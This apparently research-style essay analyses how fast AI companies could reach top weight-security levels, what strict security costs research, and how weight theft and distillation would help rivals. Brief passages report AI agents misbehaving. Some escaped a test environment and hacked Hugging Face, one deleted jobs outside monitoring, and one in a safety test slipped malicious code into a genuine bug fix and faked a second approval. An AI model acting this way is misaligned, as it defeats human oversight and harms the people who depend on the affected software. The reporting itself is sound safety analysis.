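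This result applies to filters, which an attacker can try repeatedly, seeing at once whether each attempt worked. Much of software security is similar, such as searching a program for flaws. But no one can test a building's shielding or a supplier's honesty thousands of times in a night. AI may help to design chips, plan buildings or sort through background checks, but making the chips and constructing the buildings still takes time.

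When different jobs run side by side, the slowest one determines the finish date. Suppose, for illustration, that software protection takes 12 months and a shielded data centre takes 30. If AI cuts the software work to three months, the company still needs 30 months to reach the top level of security. It would be much safer in the meantime, though, because a state could no longer use the easy ways to steal the weights.

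AI workers also need access to the systems they are meant to protect, so a company that uses them to rewrite its security software has to guard against their errors and sabotage. Some of the labour they save will therefore go into supervising them. The agent that deleted jobs on the sensitive cluster was outside all automatic monitoring.

Attackers gain labour too. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a danger spread across every stage of an attack, with hackers able to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for such attacks.

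A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests what such attacks may look like. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, deliberately giving them internet access and reducing or removing safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, as ai.rud.is describes it, a model tried to slip malicious code into an open-source program. It had picked the wrong program, but its method was good. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The same trick threatens any control that requires two people to agree, unless the company can be sure that the approvals come from different people.

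Cheaper attacks could lower a company's rating on RAND's scale even if its defenses stayed the same. If AI made hacking ten times cheaper, a criminal group with the third level's budget of $1 million could afford an operation that used to cost $10 million, the fourth level's budget. But cheap AI wouldn't give the group the legal cover or other powers of an intelligence agency. AI probably helps criminals more than it helps the strongest states, which already employ thousands of skilled people, so it may weaken SL3 protection faster than it makes SL5 harder to reach.

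Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code, which outsiders often can't see, and use their newest models before anyone else. Anthropic held back its Mythos 5 model from general release after tests showed a large gain in hacking ability, and started a joint effort to secure critical software. This head start helps less if similar models soon become available elsewhere, and according to ai.rud.is, the freely circulating GLM 5.3 is already as capable. Anthropic expects models to improve faster than defences. It also expects thieves to try harder to steal the weights as it blocks easier routes, such as distillation and access under false names.

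AI probably shortens the software part of the schedule considerably and the physical part only slightly. It is less clear how much safer the companies would be at the end, since the attackers will also have changed.

### The early move to post-quantum encryption

The companies can move quickly when a threat is concrete. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both are now speeding up their own move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The date moved from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). In March, Google had set a target of 2029 for its own migration (SiliconANGLE, *Google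 sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026), which counted as an acceleration at the time.

AI found these flaws without a quantum computer, but they probably affect the same older methods that the new cryptography replaces. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, called for an immediate change in national security systems. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. They might collect model weights that a company sends between data centres under the older encryption. A stolen model would be outdated if decrypting it took several years, but it might still be valuable if decryption took only months.

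This example is encouraging evidence that a company can change its priorities quickly. It is weaker evidence about how quickly companies could get shielded buildings or new chips, because engineers had been preparing the new encryption for years and companies can install most of it as software. The dates are also plans, and neither company has finished. The change alone wouldn't keep a state out either, because an insider with permission to read the weights doesn't have to break any encryption.

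### Which schedule is most plausible?

Published schedules differ by years, partly because they start and end at different points.

| Source | What the schedule covers | Time | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Most urgent measures | About one year | The company gives them priority |
| Dean, 2025 | From SL3 to SL5 | 12 months | Help from government and AI |
| Nevo | A national effort to secure AI against states | Two to three years | The country treats it as a sprint |
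| SL5 Task Force, 2026 | Readiness for SL5, then activation | Ready by 2028 or 2029, active within six months of a decision | Long items begin well before the decision |
| Anthropic | Broad hardening | By 1 July 2027 | The company completes a strong majority of its list |

Dean's twelve months is the most optimistic estimate for reaching SL5, the top level. It appeared in April 2025 in the security forecast for *AI 2027*, which drew partly on polls of workshop participants. Such polls can't establish how long the work takes, only how long participants expected it to take, because no AI company has reached SL5. People who choose to attend a workshop may also think differently from the engineers, builders and chipmakers who would do the work.

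OpenAI and Anthropic are now close to SL3, the starting point for Dean's twelve-month timeline, but the help that Dean assumed is less certain. Rosen was still arguing in December 2026 that the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which suggests that they don't yet get enough of either. AI progress has also been somewhat slower than in the scenario, so the AI workers that were meant to speed up the security effort will arrive later. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks are another reason to expect a longer timeline, though the company was planning without the support of a national programme.

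Dean placed the theft in early 2027, which is still in the future. The reviewers' ratings make it believable, since they imply that a serious attempt by a state would have a good chance of success. Even if Dean is right about the twelve months, a company that waits for a theft before securing its weights would protect only its next models.

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, estimates two to three years, which leaves more room for construction and manufacturing. On that estimate, a sprint starting in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2030. This is close to the Task Force's target, but the estimate and the target are not fully independent evidence, because the Task Force uses the security levels that Nevo's team defined.

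The Task Force's six-month schedule covers only the last step, so it is not necessarily faster than the others. The plan is to prepare the slow items, such as buildings and chips, in advance, so that a company can switch to full protection soon after it or the government decides that a model needs it. If the buildings and chips are ready in January 2029 and the decision comes in March, the company could be secure by September. If the decision comes in mid-2027, the company still has to wait for the buildings and chips. One practical advantage is that a company can start on them years before it asks its researchers to work in isolation.

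A determined company could probably resist most criminal groups throughout 2027 if it keeps up with attackers who use AI. Protection against ordinary state operations, RAND's fourth security level (SL4), might follow in 2028 or 2029 if the government helps. Reaching SL5 before 2029 would require an early start on construction, suitable chips and few delays, and there is little sign yet of a programme on that scale. These dates are rough judgements, and the SL4 date is especially uncertain because most published schedules concern SL5.

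Whether that is soon enough depends on when AI can do most AI research. If that happens in 2027 or early 2028, the developer will almost certainly lack security that can stop a leading state from stealing the weights. If it happens in the 2030s, even the slower schedules leave enough time, but only if companies start the longest security projects within the next few years.

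## Would strong security speed up or slow down the developers who adopt it?

Strong security will probably slow a developer at first, because the protections interfere with everyday research. The developer could recover some of that time if security helps it avoid a pause or makes research a better investment. Security could also protect a lead large enough for the developer to slow down on purpose. No developer appears to have published a measurement of the overall effect.

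### Research on an isolated network

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes how a company would work at RAND's top security level. The company would develop, train and use its protected models on an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the internet or any other network. If a researcher wanted a new dataset or a public code library, the files would first go to a separate staging area, where software would check them for hidden attacks, such as poisoned training data, and people would review whatever the software flagged. The draft lists this screening among its open questions, because no known method reliably catches such attacks by a sophisticated adversary. A cautious filter would hold up a lot of harmless material.

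The weights would be stored inside this network in *weight enclaves*, groups of computers that run only code the company has tested and digitally signed. The draft bans interactive coding there. At present, a researcher puzzled by a model's behaviour can change a line of code and rerun it perhaps twenty times in an afternoon. If testing and signing took an hour each time, twenty attempts would take two and a half working days.

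This rule would slow some kinds of research much more than others. Training a model, fine-tuning it and studying its inner workings all require direct access to the weights, so they would have to happen in an enclave. Much safety research needs such access. Researchers could still try out new code quickly on the rest of the isolated network, and AI systems could run experiments there in confined environments. A company could also save time by approving flexible tools in advance, so that researchers only had to change the settings.

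A shortage of suitable chips might cause a larger delay. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether chips with the necessary protections will be available in time, or whether companies can stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data. A company that switched to full protection before it had enough of these chips would have less computing power for its best models, even if its researchers adapted well.

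### Training at more than one site

Developers sometimes spread a training run over several data centres to get enough chips and electricity. The computers then have to exchange *gradients*, the corrections that training makes to the weights, usually every few seconds. Under the draft, each enclave would have to stay within a single facility, and no network could connect two enclaves directly. Anything over the limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted drives.

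A full set of gradients can be as large as the model itself. If couriers carried the drives once a day, each site would train its own copy for a day before combining the results, and the copies would drift apart. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They accept that training across sites may be infeasible under these rules. They might relax the rule if encrypted long-distance links could resist attack by a state, but they leave that question open.

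The problem affects only companies that can't fit their largest training run into one site. They would have to train a smaller model, use a less efficient method or wait for a bigger site, which might slow them down more than all the inconvenience to their researchers.

### What a cap on outgoing data would restrict

If hardware limited everything leaving the enclave to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy out 2 terabytes of weights, even using the whole connection. Compressing the weights would weaken this protection by shortening the transfer.

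The limit of one megabyte per second also applies to legitimate transfers. A researcher taking out 100 gigabytes of recordings of a model's internal activity would wait about 28 hours, even if nobody else were using the connection. Text takes up much less space. At four bytes per token, the limit allows 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 copies of a model that each write 50 tokens per second. A company with automated researchers might want to run many more copies than that.

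Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to use less bandwidth. The company could keep a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the answers. If reasoning made up 90% of the text, the same connection would serve 50,000 copies. The protected model could also write general plans for experiments, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. But these methods give people and monitoring systems outside the enclave less to inspect.

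Milder limits on outgoing data are already in use. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes preliminary limits that help the company detect and block unusual outgoing traffic. To set them, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made it better at detecting and responding to attacks. The burden on developers depends on how tight the limit is, and Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet chosen a figure.

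### Fewer people, fewer shared ideas

Security also slows research by restricting who can work on what. Under the draft, people could reach the isolated network only from shielded rooms without phones, wireless devices or video calls. Only staff with the highest clearance could enter unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Mehta reports that Rosen thinks the measures needed against states, including tighter limits on employees' access, could slow model development.

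A company can protect its model weights without stopping researchers from talking, since they can discuss a method without being able to copy the model. Protecting algorithmic secrets, however, means limiting those conversations. If a company divided 1,000 researchers into ten closed groups of 100, about 90% of the possible pairs of colleagues could no longer discuss their research. Most of those pairs would never have spoken anyway, but a few might have combined two findings into a better method or saved each other from repeating a failed experiment.

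The usual historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, told most workers only what they needed for their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard later complained that these restrictions had delayed the bomb. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed one another's work. The project shows that research can move fast under strict security against outsiders, at least with enormous resources. We don't know how much the internal restrictions slowed the work, because nobody ran the same project without them.

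Vetting could also shrink the pool of researchers. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or whether private companies can vet anyone well enough without government help. A company that excluded experienced researchers, or left them waiting for clearance, would lose some of their expertise.

Strong security would slow small companies the most. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), recounts a warning that a 30-person startup might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. A large company can hire a separate security team.

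### Avoiding a pause

Weak security can slow a developer down if its own rules require it to wait. Most leading companies have published *safety frameworks*, in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Painter explained that the original idea was for a company to stop developing more capable models if it reached a dangerous level of ability before its safeguards were ready, and to resume once they were. Under such a rule, a company that had prepared its security early could avoid the delay.

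The frameworks are weaker than this in practice. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, instead recommended security roughly at RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider that point reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly helped double the rate of AI progress. The company wrote that it could not commit to following the recommendation alone, though it made some commitments that apply if its competitors do the same.

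Google DeepMind also recommended roughly SL4 security for AI that does research with almost no human involvement, according to AI Lab Watch. DeepMind said that whether it adopted its recommended security levels might depend on other companies. OpenAI, too, reserved the right, subject to several conditions, to lower its requirements if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Companies can't easily rely on one another to maintain strong security, because outsiders can't check it.

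OpenAI has come closest to putting the idea into practice. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as at release, for models that reach a capability level called Critical. A model reaches this level in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted the company's pledge to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. Specifying standards is easier than meeting them, and the framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject their safety group's advice.

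In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. The company's agents had also recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended many other jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It has since released Astra models to the public.

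These events are the closest we have to a measurement of how much security slows a developer. The pause delayed the affected training by about two weeks, but the other suspensions lasted longer, and OpenAI didn't say how much time it lost overall. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the *inference* (running of models) it monitored. If monitored inference took up 30% of a company's research computing, monitoring would use another 6%.

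OpenAI was mainly guarding against its own models, not thieves, so the figures don't transfer directly to weight security. But the protections overlap a lot, since the company isolated its networks more strongly and reduced access to its systems. The work was also an emergency repair, and a company that had built these protections in advance might have avoided much of the delay, which would be consistent with the argument for early security.

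Companies still have a lot of freedom to ignore their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major decisions like pausing, and often didn't make clear who would decide. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is uncertain what counts as a violation, and even the maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

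The time that security saves therefore depends on whether the company would have paused without it. Suppose a company with weak security is required to pause for six months, and there is a 20% chance that it would comply. Good security then saves 1.2 months on average, as much as a company loses in a year from a 10% slowdown. A binding law could raise the expected saving to nearly six months, but under present frameworks the saving is probably smaller than the time lost to isolation.

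Governments have already held up models for reasons other than the risk of theft. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These restrictions concerned who could use the models and what they could do, so better protection against theft might not have prevented them.

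### A better return on research

Developers might spend more on research if they could keep the results to themselves. Economists make a similar case for patents. Keeping results private may also become more valuable over time. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as AI automates AI research, a model's value will come more from the work it does inside the company and less from selling access to customers.

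In an invented example, a company's research project costs $10 billion and would bring in $12 billion if nobody stole the results. There is a 30% chance of a theft that halves this income, so the expected income without security is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = $10.2 billion. The company would go ahead with or without security. If the project cost $11 billion, it would be worthwhile only with security. Security therefore leads to extra research only where the risk of theft would otherwise have stopped a project.

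There is little sign that many projects are in this position. OpenAI and Anthropic have invested heavily in new models while their security reviews put them at or below SL3. A foreign intelligence service that ran a stolen model in secret wouldn't take their customers, so the theft could harm the country much more than the company. Security also doesn't stop competitors from finding the same method independently.

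Even where theft reduces profits, preventing it can either increase or decrease a company's effort. A company whose discoveries leak quickly has to keep making new ones to stay ahead, and security that protects its lead can let it slow down. Others in the field may also learn less from a company with strong security. The effect on investment is probably positive but small, though no source estimates its size.

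### Using a secure lead to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down automated AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown at the time. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. The full text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes strong competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

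A secure lead would relieve some of that pressure. If a developer is seven months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, it can work at half speed for 14 months before the rival catches up. If a theft has reduced the lead to two months, the developer can do so for only four. Security delays the milestone if the leader uses the extra time, perhaps to test its models more carefully. Aschenbrenner and others who want a secure lead would count this delay as a benefit.

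The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, assessed the statement and proposed a narrower meaning for "pacing". The government and companies would first agree on thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety research, protecting society or spreading the use of existing AI. IFP noted that under such a policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today. An automated coder might arrive on the same date as it would without the policy, since the thresholds would probably apply to later stages of automation.

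One group of IFP's 23 recommendations is meant to extend the US lead and so give the country more time. One recommendation in this group is for government agencies and research centres to agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. This could make security less of a burden, because companies wouldn't each have to find out which arrangements let researchers work. The group also covers chip exports, distillation and electricity supply, since the lead could shrink for reasons other than theft.

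If a US company slowed down, an American competitor could pass it even if its lead over China were secure from theft. This is partly why the signatories wanted government help. thezvi, who supports the statement, also doubts that leaders would often be willing to use up their whole lead. Any company that valued being first more than the extra time would not slow down.

An agreement to slow down could also make strong security achievable by allowing time to develop it. The signatories listed developing security measures among the things for which society might need to buy time. Such an agreement could also make some security measures unnecessary. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers and states that follow credible shared safety rules wouldn't need to count as threats to one another's weights. Without an agreement, security alone probably wouldn't persuade a leading company to slow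 down much.

### Preparing without slowing down

A company might be able to avoid much of the slowdown until it needs the protection. The SL5 Task Force's plan, which it calls *optionality*, is meant to allow this by preparing in advance the measures that take a long time to set up. AI Lab Watch also favours this approach, and suggests starting with work that future AI systems won't be able to speed up much. In the meantime, researchers can keep their internet access and usual tools.

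This is a good answer to the claim that companies must choose between speed and any progress on security. Preparation still takes money and the time of scarce specialists. Anthropic, for example, postponed its isolated network so that the same people could fix ordinary weaknesses. But preparation takes far less of the researchers' time than working under full restrictions would.

Switching on the protections would be the harder part. In August, OpenAI had to review its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and a company moving to SL5 would have much more to change. The switch would also come at a time when delays set a company back further. AI Lab Watch estimates that AI which makes a company's employees ten times faster would roughly triple the pace of AI progress. At that pace, a one-month delay would lose as much progress as a three-month delay does now.

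Some restrictions would matter less by then. AI systems doing the research could work inside the isolated network all the time, and the company might depend less on selling its best model to customers. But the limit on outgoing data could become a bigger problem, because many more AI researchers would be sharing it. Regular rehearsals on part of the company's research would show which effect was larger before the company had to commit.

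### How large a cost would matter

Aschenbrenner's 10% was an illustration, and AI Lab Watch based its view that SL5 would be "very costly" on conversations with security specialists. Anthropic's trials of research under extreme security could provide better evidence because they were designed largely to measure lost productivity. A useful measurement would compare how long the same research takes with and without the restrictions and include the time spent moving to the new system.

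The table converts possible slowdowns into delays, using the arithmetic from the first section. It leaves out any pause the company avoids and any extra investment.

| Loss of overall research speed | Delay after 6 months | Delay after 12 months | Delay after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 months | 0.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
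| 50% | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A loss of 2% would hardly matter to a company's plans. A 10% loss would cause a noticeable delay but leave most of a seven-month lead, so security would be worth the delay if it prevented a theft that would have saved the follower more than two or three months. A 30% loss lasting two years would use up the entire lead. A company could accept that if its competitors followed the same rules, but it would have little reason to do so alone.

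Full protection could plausibly slow a company by 10% to 30% if it can train its best models at one site. This is a guess, and the slowdown would probably be worse in the first months. A company that needs several sites could be slowed much more unless it finds a secure way to connect them.

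## How much would stolen or copied models speed up rivals?

A developer that slows down for security gives up some of its own progress to keep a rival from gaining even more. Stealing the leading model could cut a rival's lag from seven months to about one, although the gap would then start to widen again. Protecting the weights doesn't stop rivals from learning through published research, people who change jobs, or distillation.

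### The record of theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that many governments support, reported that no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That now needs a small correction. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. The second attack came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The intruders gained access to a few customers' unfinished model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

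The weights may have been worth little. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes them as incomplete rather than unfinished. An unfinished model may still run, but a file with missing parts probably won't. The attackers mainly wanted access tokens to resell to people who wanted to use AI models at someone else's expense.

No theft of a leading developer's best model appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen one, because a state that did would want to keep it secret and the company might not have noticed.

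### The US warning about distillation

Distillation has left a much longer public record. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused six companies of it: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models process, in millions of exchanges with US models. That is very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, or a page or two of text.

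US developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly went through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If a US company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies particularly wanted the models' written reasoning, which teaches a student model more than the final answers do. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

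The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the data may have been cheap. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $200,000. If the agencies are right, the more important omission is the research and computing power that US companies had put into the models that produced the data.

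Some of the dates in the warning are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they list GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those US models. But these three came out in August and September 2025, and R1 came out that January, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI models. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, so the inconsistency may just be careless drafting, but it makes the list poor evidence about R1.

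China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry defended distillation more than it denied that it had happened. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports but that China's progress came from self-reliance, as quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The six companies don't appear to have replied publicly.

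The agencies were also urging US companies to share intelligence about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The agencies claim that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but don't give a figure, so their warning is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it helped.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. On this scale, every leading model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

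In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so China's lag behind American models in 2026 has probably been about four months too, or a little less if Chinese companies have better models that they haven't released as open weights.

The shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese models have moved closer to the leaders in ability. The average gap in 2026 was eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 and strong Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 145, a gap of nearly nine points. The leaders now seem to gain that many points in less time, which shortens the lag in months even if the difference in ability stays the same.

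Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These figures probably come from different tests or methods, since the gap is unlikely to have more than tripled between March and May and then fallen by two thirds by October. Converting any of them into months would require knowing how fast the scores normally rise.

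Results for a single model are hard to interpret too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it in July, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably make K3 look better than it is. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the leaders might be further ahead than the comparisons suggest.

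### Does distillation explain the lag?

A follower that learns from a leader's released models will always be somewhat behind, because it has to wait for each release, collect the model's answers and train on them. The Chinese lag fits this pattern, but a follower that learns from research papers or from the leader's former engineers would also stay a few months behind. We therefore can't tell from the lag alone which route matters most.

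The efficiency of Chinese models gives some support to the distillation theory. DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the index in May 2025, three months after Anthropic released it, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computing power for training. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, industry-wide improvements in methods would take about 24 months to cut the required computing power to an eighth. DeepSeek did it in three, so it must have had some other advantage, and the agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models it distilled.

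However, the original R1 scored 139 in January 2025, only two points below Claude 3.7, which Anthropic hadn't yet released. The strongest model on the agencies' list available by then was GPT-4o, which scored about 130. Copying GPT-4o's answers can't easily explain a model about nine points better. DeepSeek may have distilled other models that the agencies didn't list, or its engineers may have found more efficient methods. The estimates of computing power are also uncertain, and the eight-month trend covers 2012 to 2023, so progress may have sped up since.

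The lag dates back to 2023, while the agencies date the campaigns from "at least" late 2024. Distillation could have started earlier, but the timing is another reason to doubt that it is the whole explanation.

The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, so a rival's lag behind o3 is four months longer if measured from the announcement. Measuring from release understates the lead of a US company that tests its models for months before releasing them.

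The best test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind US ones if US companies manage to block distillation. The lag should grow within a generation or two of models if distillation is the main reason it is short, and hardly change if published research, talent and more efficient methods matter more. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies some time, perhaps a few months, but there is no good estimate yet. The strongest claims on either side come from governments with an interest in the answer.

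### What a rival gains from each route

Theft of weights, theft of secrets and distillation affect a rival's progress differently.

| What the rival obtains | Immediate gain | Later gain | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model as it was on the day of the theft | Little, unless the model helps with research | Chips to run it |
| Algorithmic secrets | None until it trains a new model | Better results from each later model | Chips, data and engineers |
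| A model's answers | Part of the model's behaviour, after training | More, if access continues | A good model of its own to train |

If methods double in efficiency every eight months, a rival that steals seven months' worth of them at once benefits as much as if it had about 1.8 times as many chips. It keeps that gain, but the leader goes on finding new methods, so the rival needs a continuing source of secrets to keep up.

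A continuing source of secrets is hard to prevent because secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while weights can stay on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain secrets, many of which don't involve hacking. For example, an employee might say too much at a conference or leave a screen visible to a visitor. The experts they consulted thought attacks through people were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

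Protecting only the weights would leave a company's secrets exposed, and those are the source of long-term gains. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The weights still need protection, because a thief could learn some of the secrets from a stolen model.

A rival distilling a leader's models gets answers only to the questions it asks, and only from models the leader sells access to. It also needs a capable model of its own to train on those answers. But the leader can't eliminate the risk without cutting off its customers, because honest customers want the same answers.

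### How chips limit a thief

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, carry out the experiments it suggests and train the next one. Export controls have limited but not cut off China's supply of advanced chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

As a rough estimate, $3 billion would buy 100,000 chips, assuming $30,000 per chip. If a stolen 2-terabyte model needs 32 chips to run, the thief could set up about 3,000 installations. If each worked on 50 tasks at once, together they would be equivalent to about 150,000 copies of the model. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't stop a state from using the model for spying, hacking or a large research project.

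The leader might still have ten times as many chips, though, and so run ten times as many copies. The thief's copies would also compete for chips with its experiments and training runs. If 150,000 AI researchers have no computing power left to test their ideas, most of their work is wasted. Chips matter most for how quickly the thief can improve the stolen model.

### How long a stolen model stays useful

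Suppose a rival is seven months behind when it steals the leading model, and needs one month to get it working. The leader moves ahead by a month in that time, so the rival starts one month behind. If the rival then advances at 60% of the leader's pace, it falls behind by another 0.4 months every month:

gap after *t* months of use = 1 + 0.4 × *t*

The gap widens to three months after five months, to five after ten, and back to its original seven after 15. If the rival began only four months behind, as Chinese companies may be now, the gap would return to four months in half the time, after seven and a half months.

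The result depends heavily on the rival's pace, as the table shows for a rival that began seven months behind.

| Rival's pace compared with the leader's | Months of use before the old gap returns |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 |
| 60% | 15 |
| 80% | 30 |
| 100% | Never |

A rival that has stayed seven months behind for years has matched the leader's pace. It might slow down after the theft because much of its earlier progress came from copying. Once it is only a month behind, it has far fewer papers and released models to learn from than it did at seven months. It has to make more of its own discoveries, and it may not understand how the stolen model was made. If it does slow down, the gap would tend to return to its old size, and the rival would then speed up again.

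The theft would have a more lasting effect on a rival that was going to advance at 60% of the leader's pace anyway. After 16 months, that rival would be 13.4 months behind without the stolen model and seven months behind with it. The gap would be back to its size before the theft, but the rival would still be 6.4 months better off.

A spy who can steal one model may also be able to steal the next. If the rival steals a new model every 12 months, its gap grows from one month to 5.8 months between thefts, averaging 3.4 months. Companies can limit the damage by finding out how the first theft happened, which is one reason to invest in detection as well as prevention.

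The smallest lag Epoch AI has recorded is four months. If a Chinese company had stolen a leading model and released it under its own name, the lag would probably have fallen below that. This is weak evidence against such a theft, but it doesn't rule out theft by a state that uses the model only in secret.

### When the stolen model can do research

If the stolen model can do AI research, it raises the thief's pace as well as its starting point. Suppose the model triples the leader's pace, so that the leader makes three months' worth of today's progress every month. The rival makes 0.6 months' worth on its own, or 1.8 with the stolen model.

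The rival again needs a month to get the model working, by which time it is three months' worth of progress behind. After a year of use, it is 3 + 12 × 1.2 = 17.4 months' worth behind, a distance the leader covered in about six months. Without the theft, the rival would have been 38.2 months' worth behind, which took the leader nearly 13 months. The theft has therefore roughly halved the lag in calendar time, and the rival keeps getting further ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

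These numbers probably overstate the benefit, since a rival would eventually build or distil a research model of its own. They also depend on the rival having enough chips to triple its pace, as the leader did. With fewer chips, it might only double its pace.

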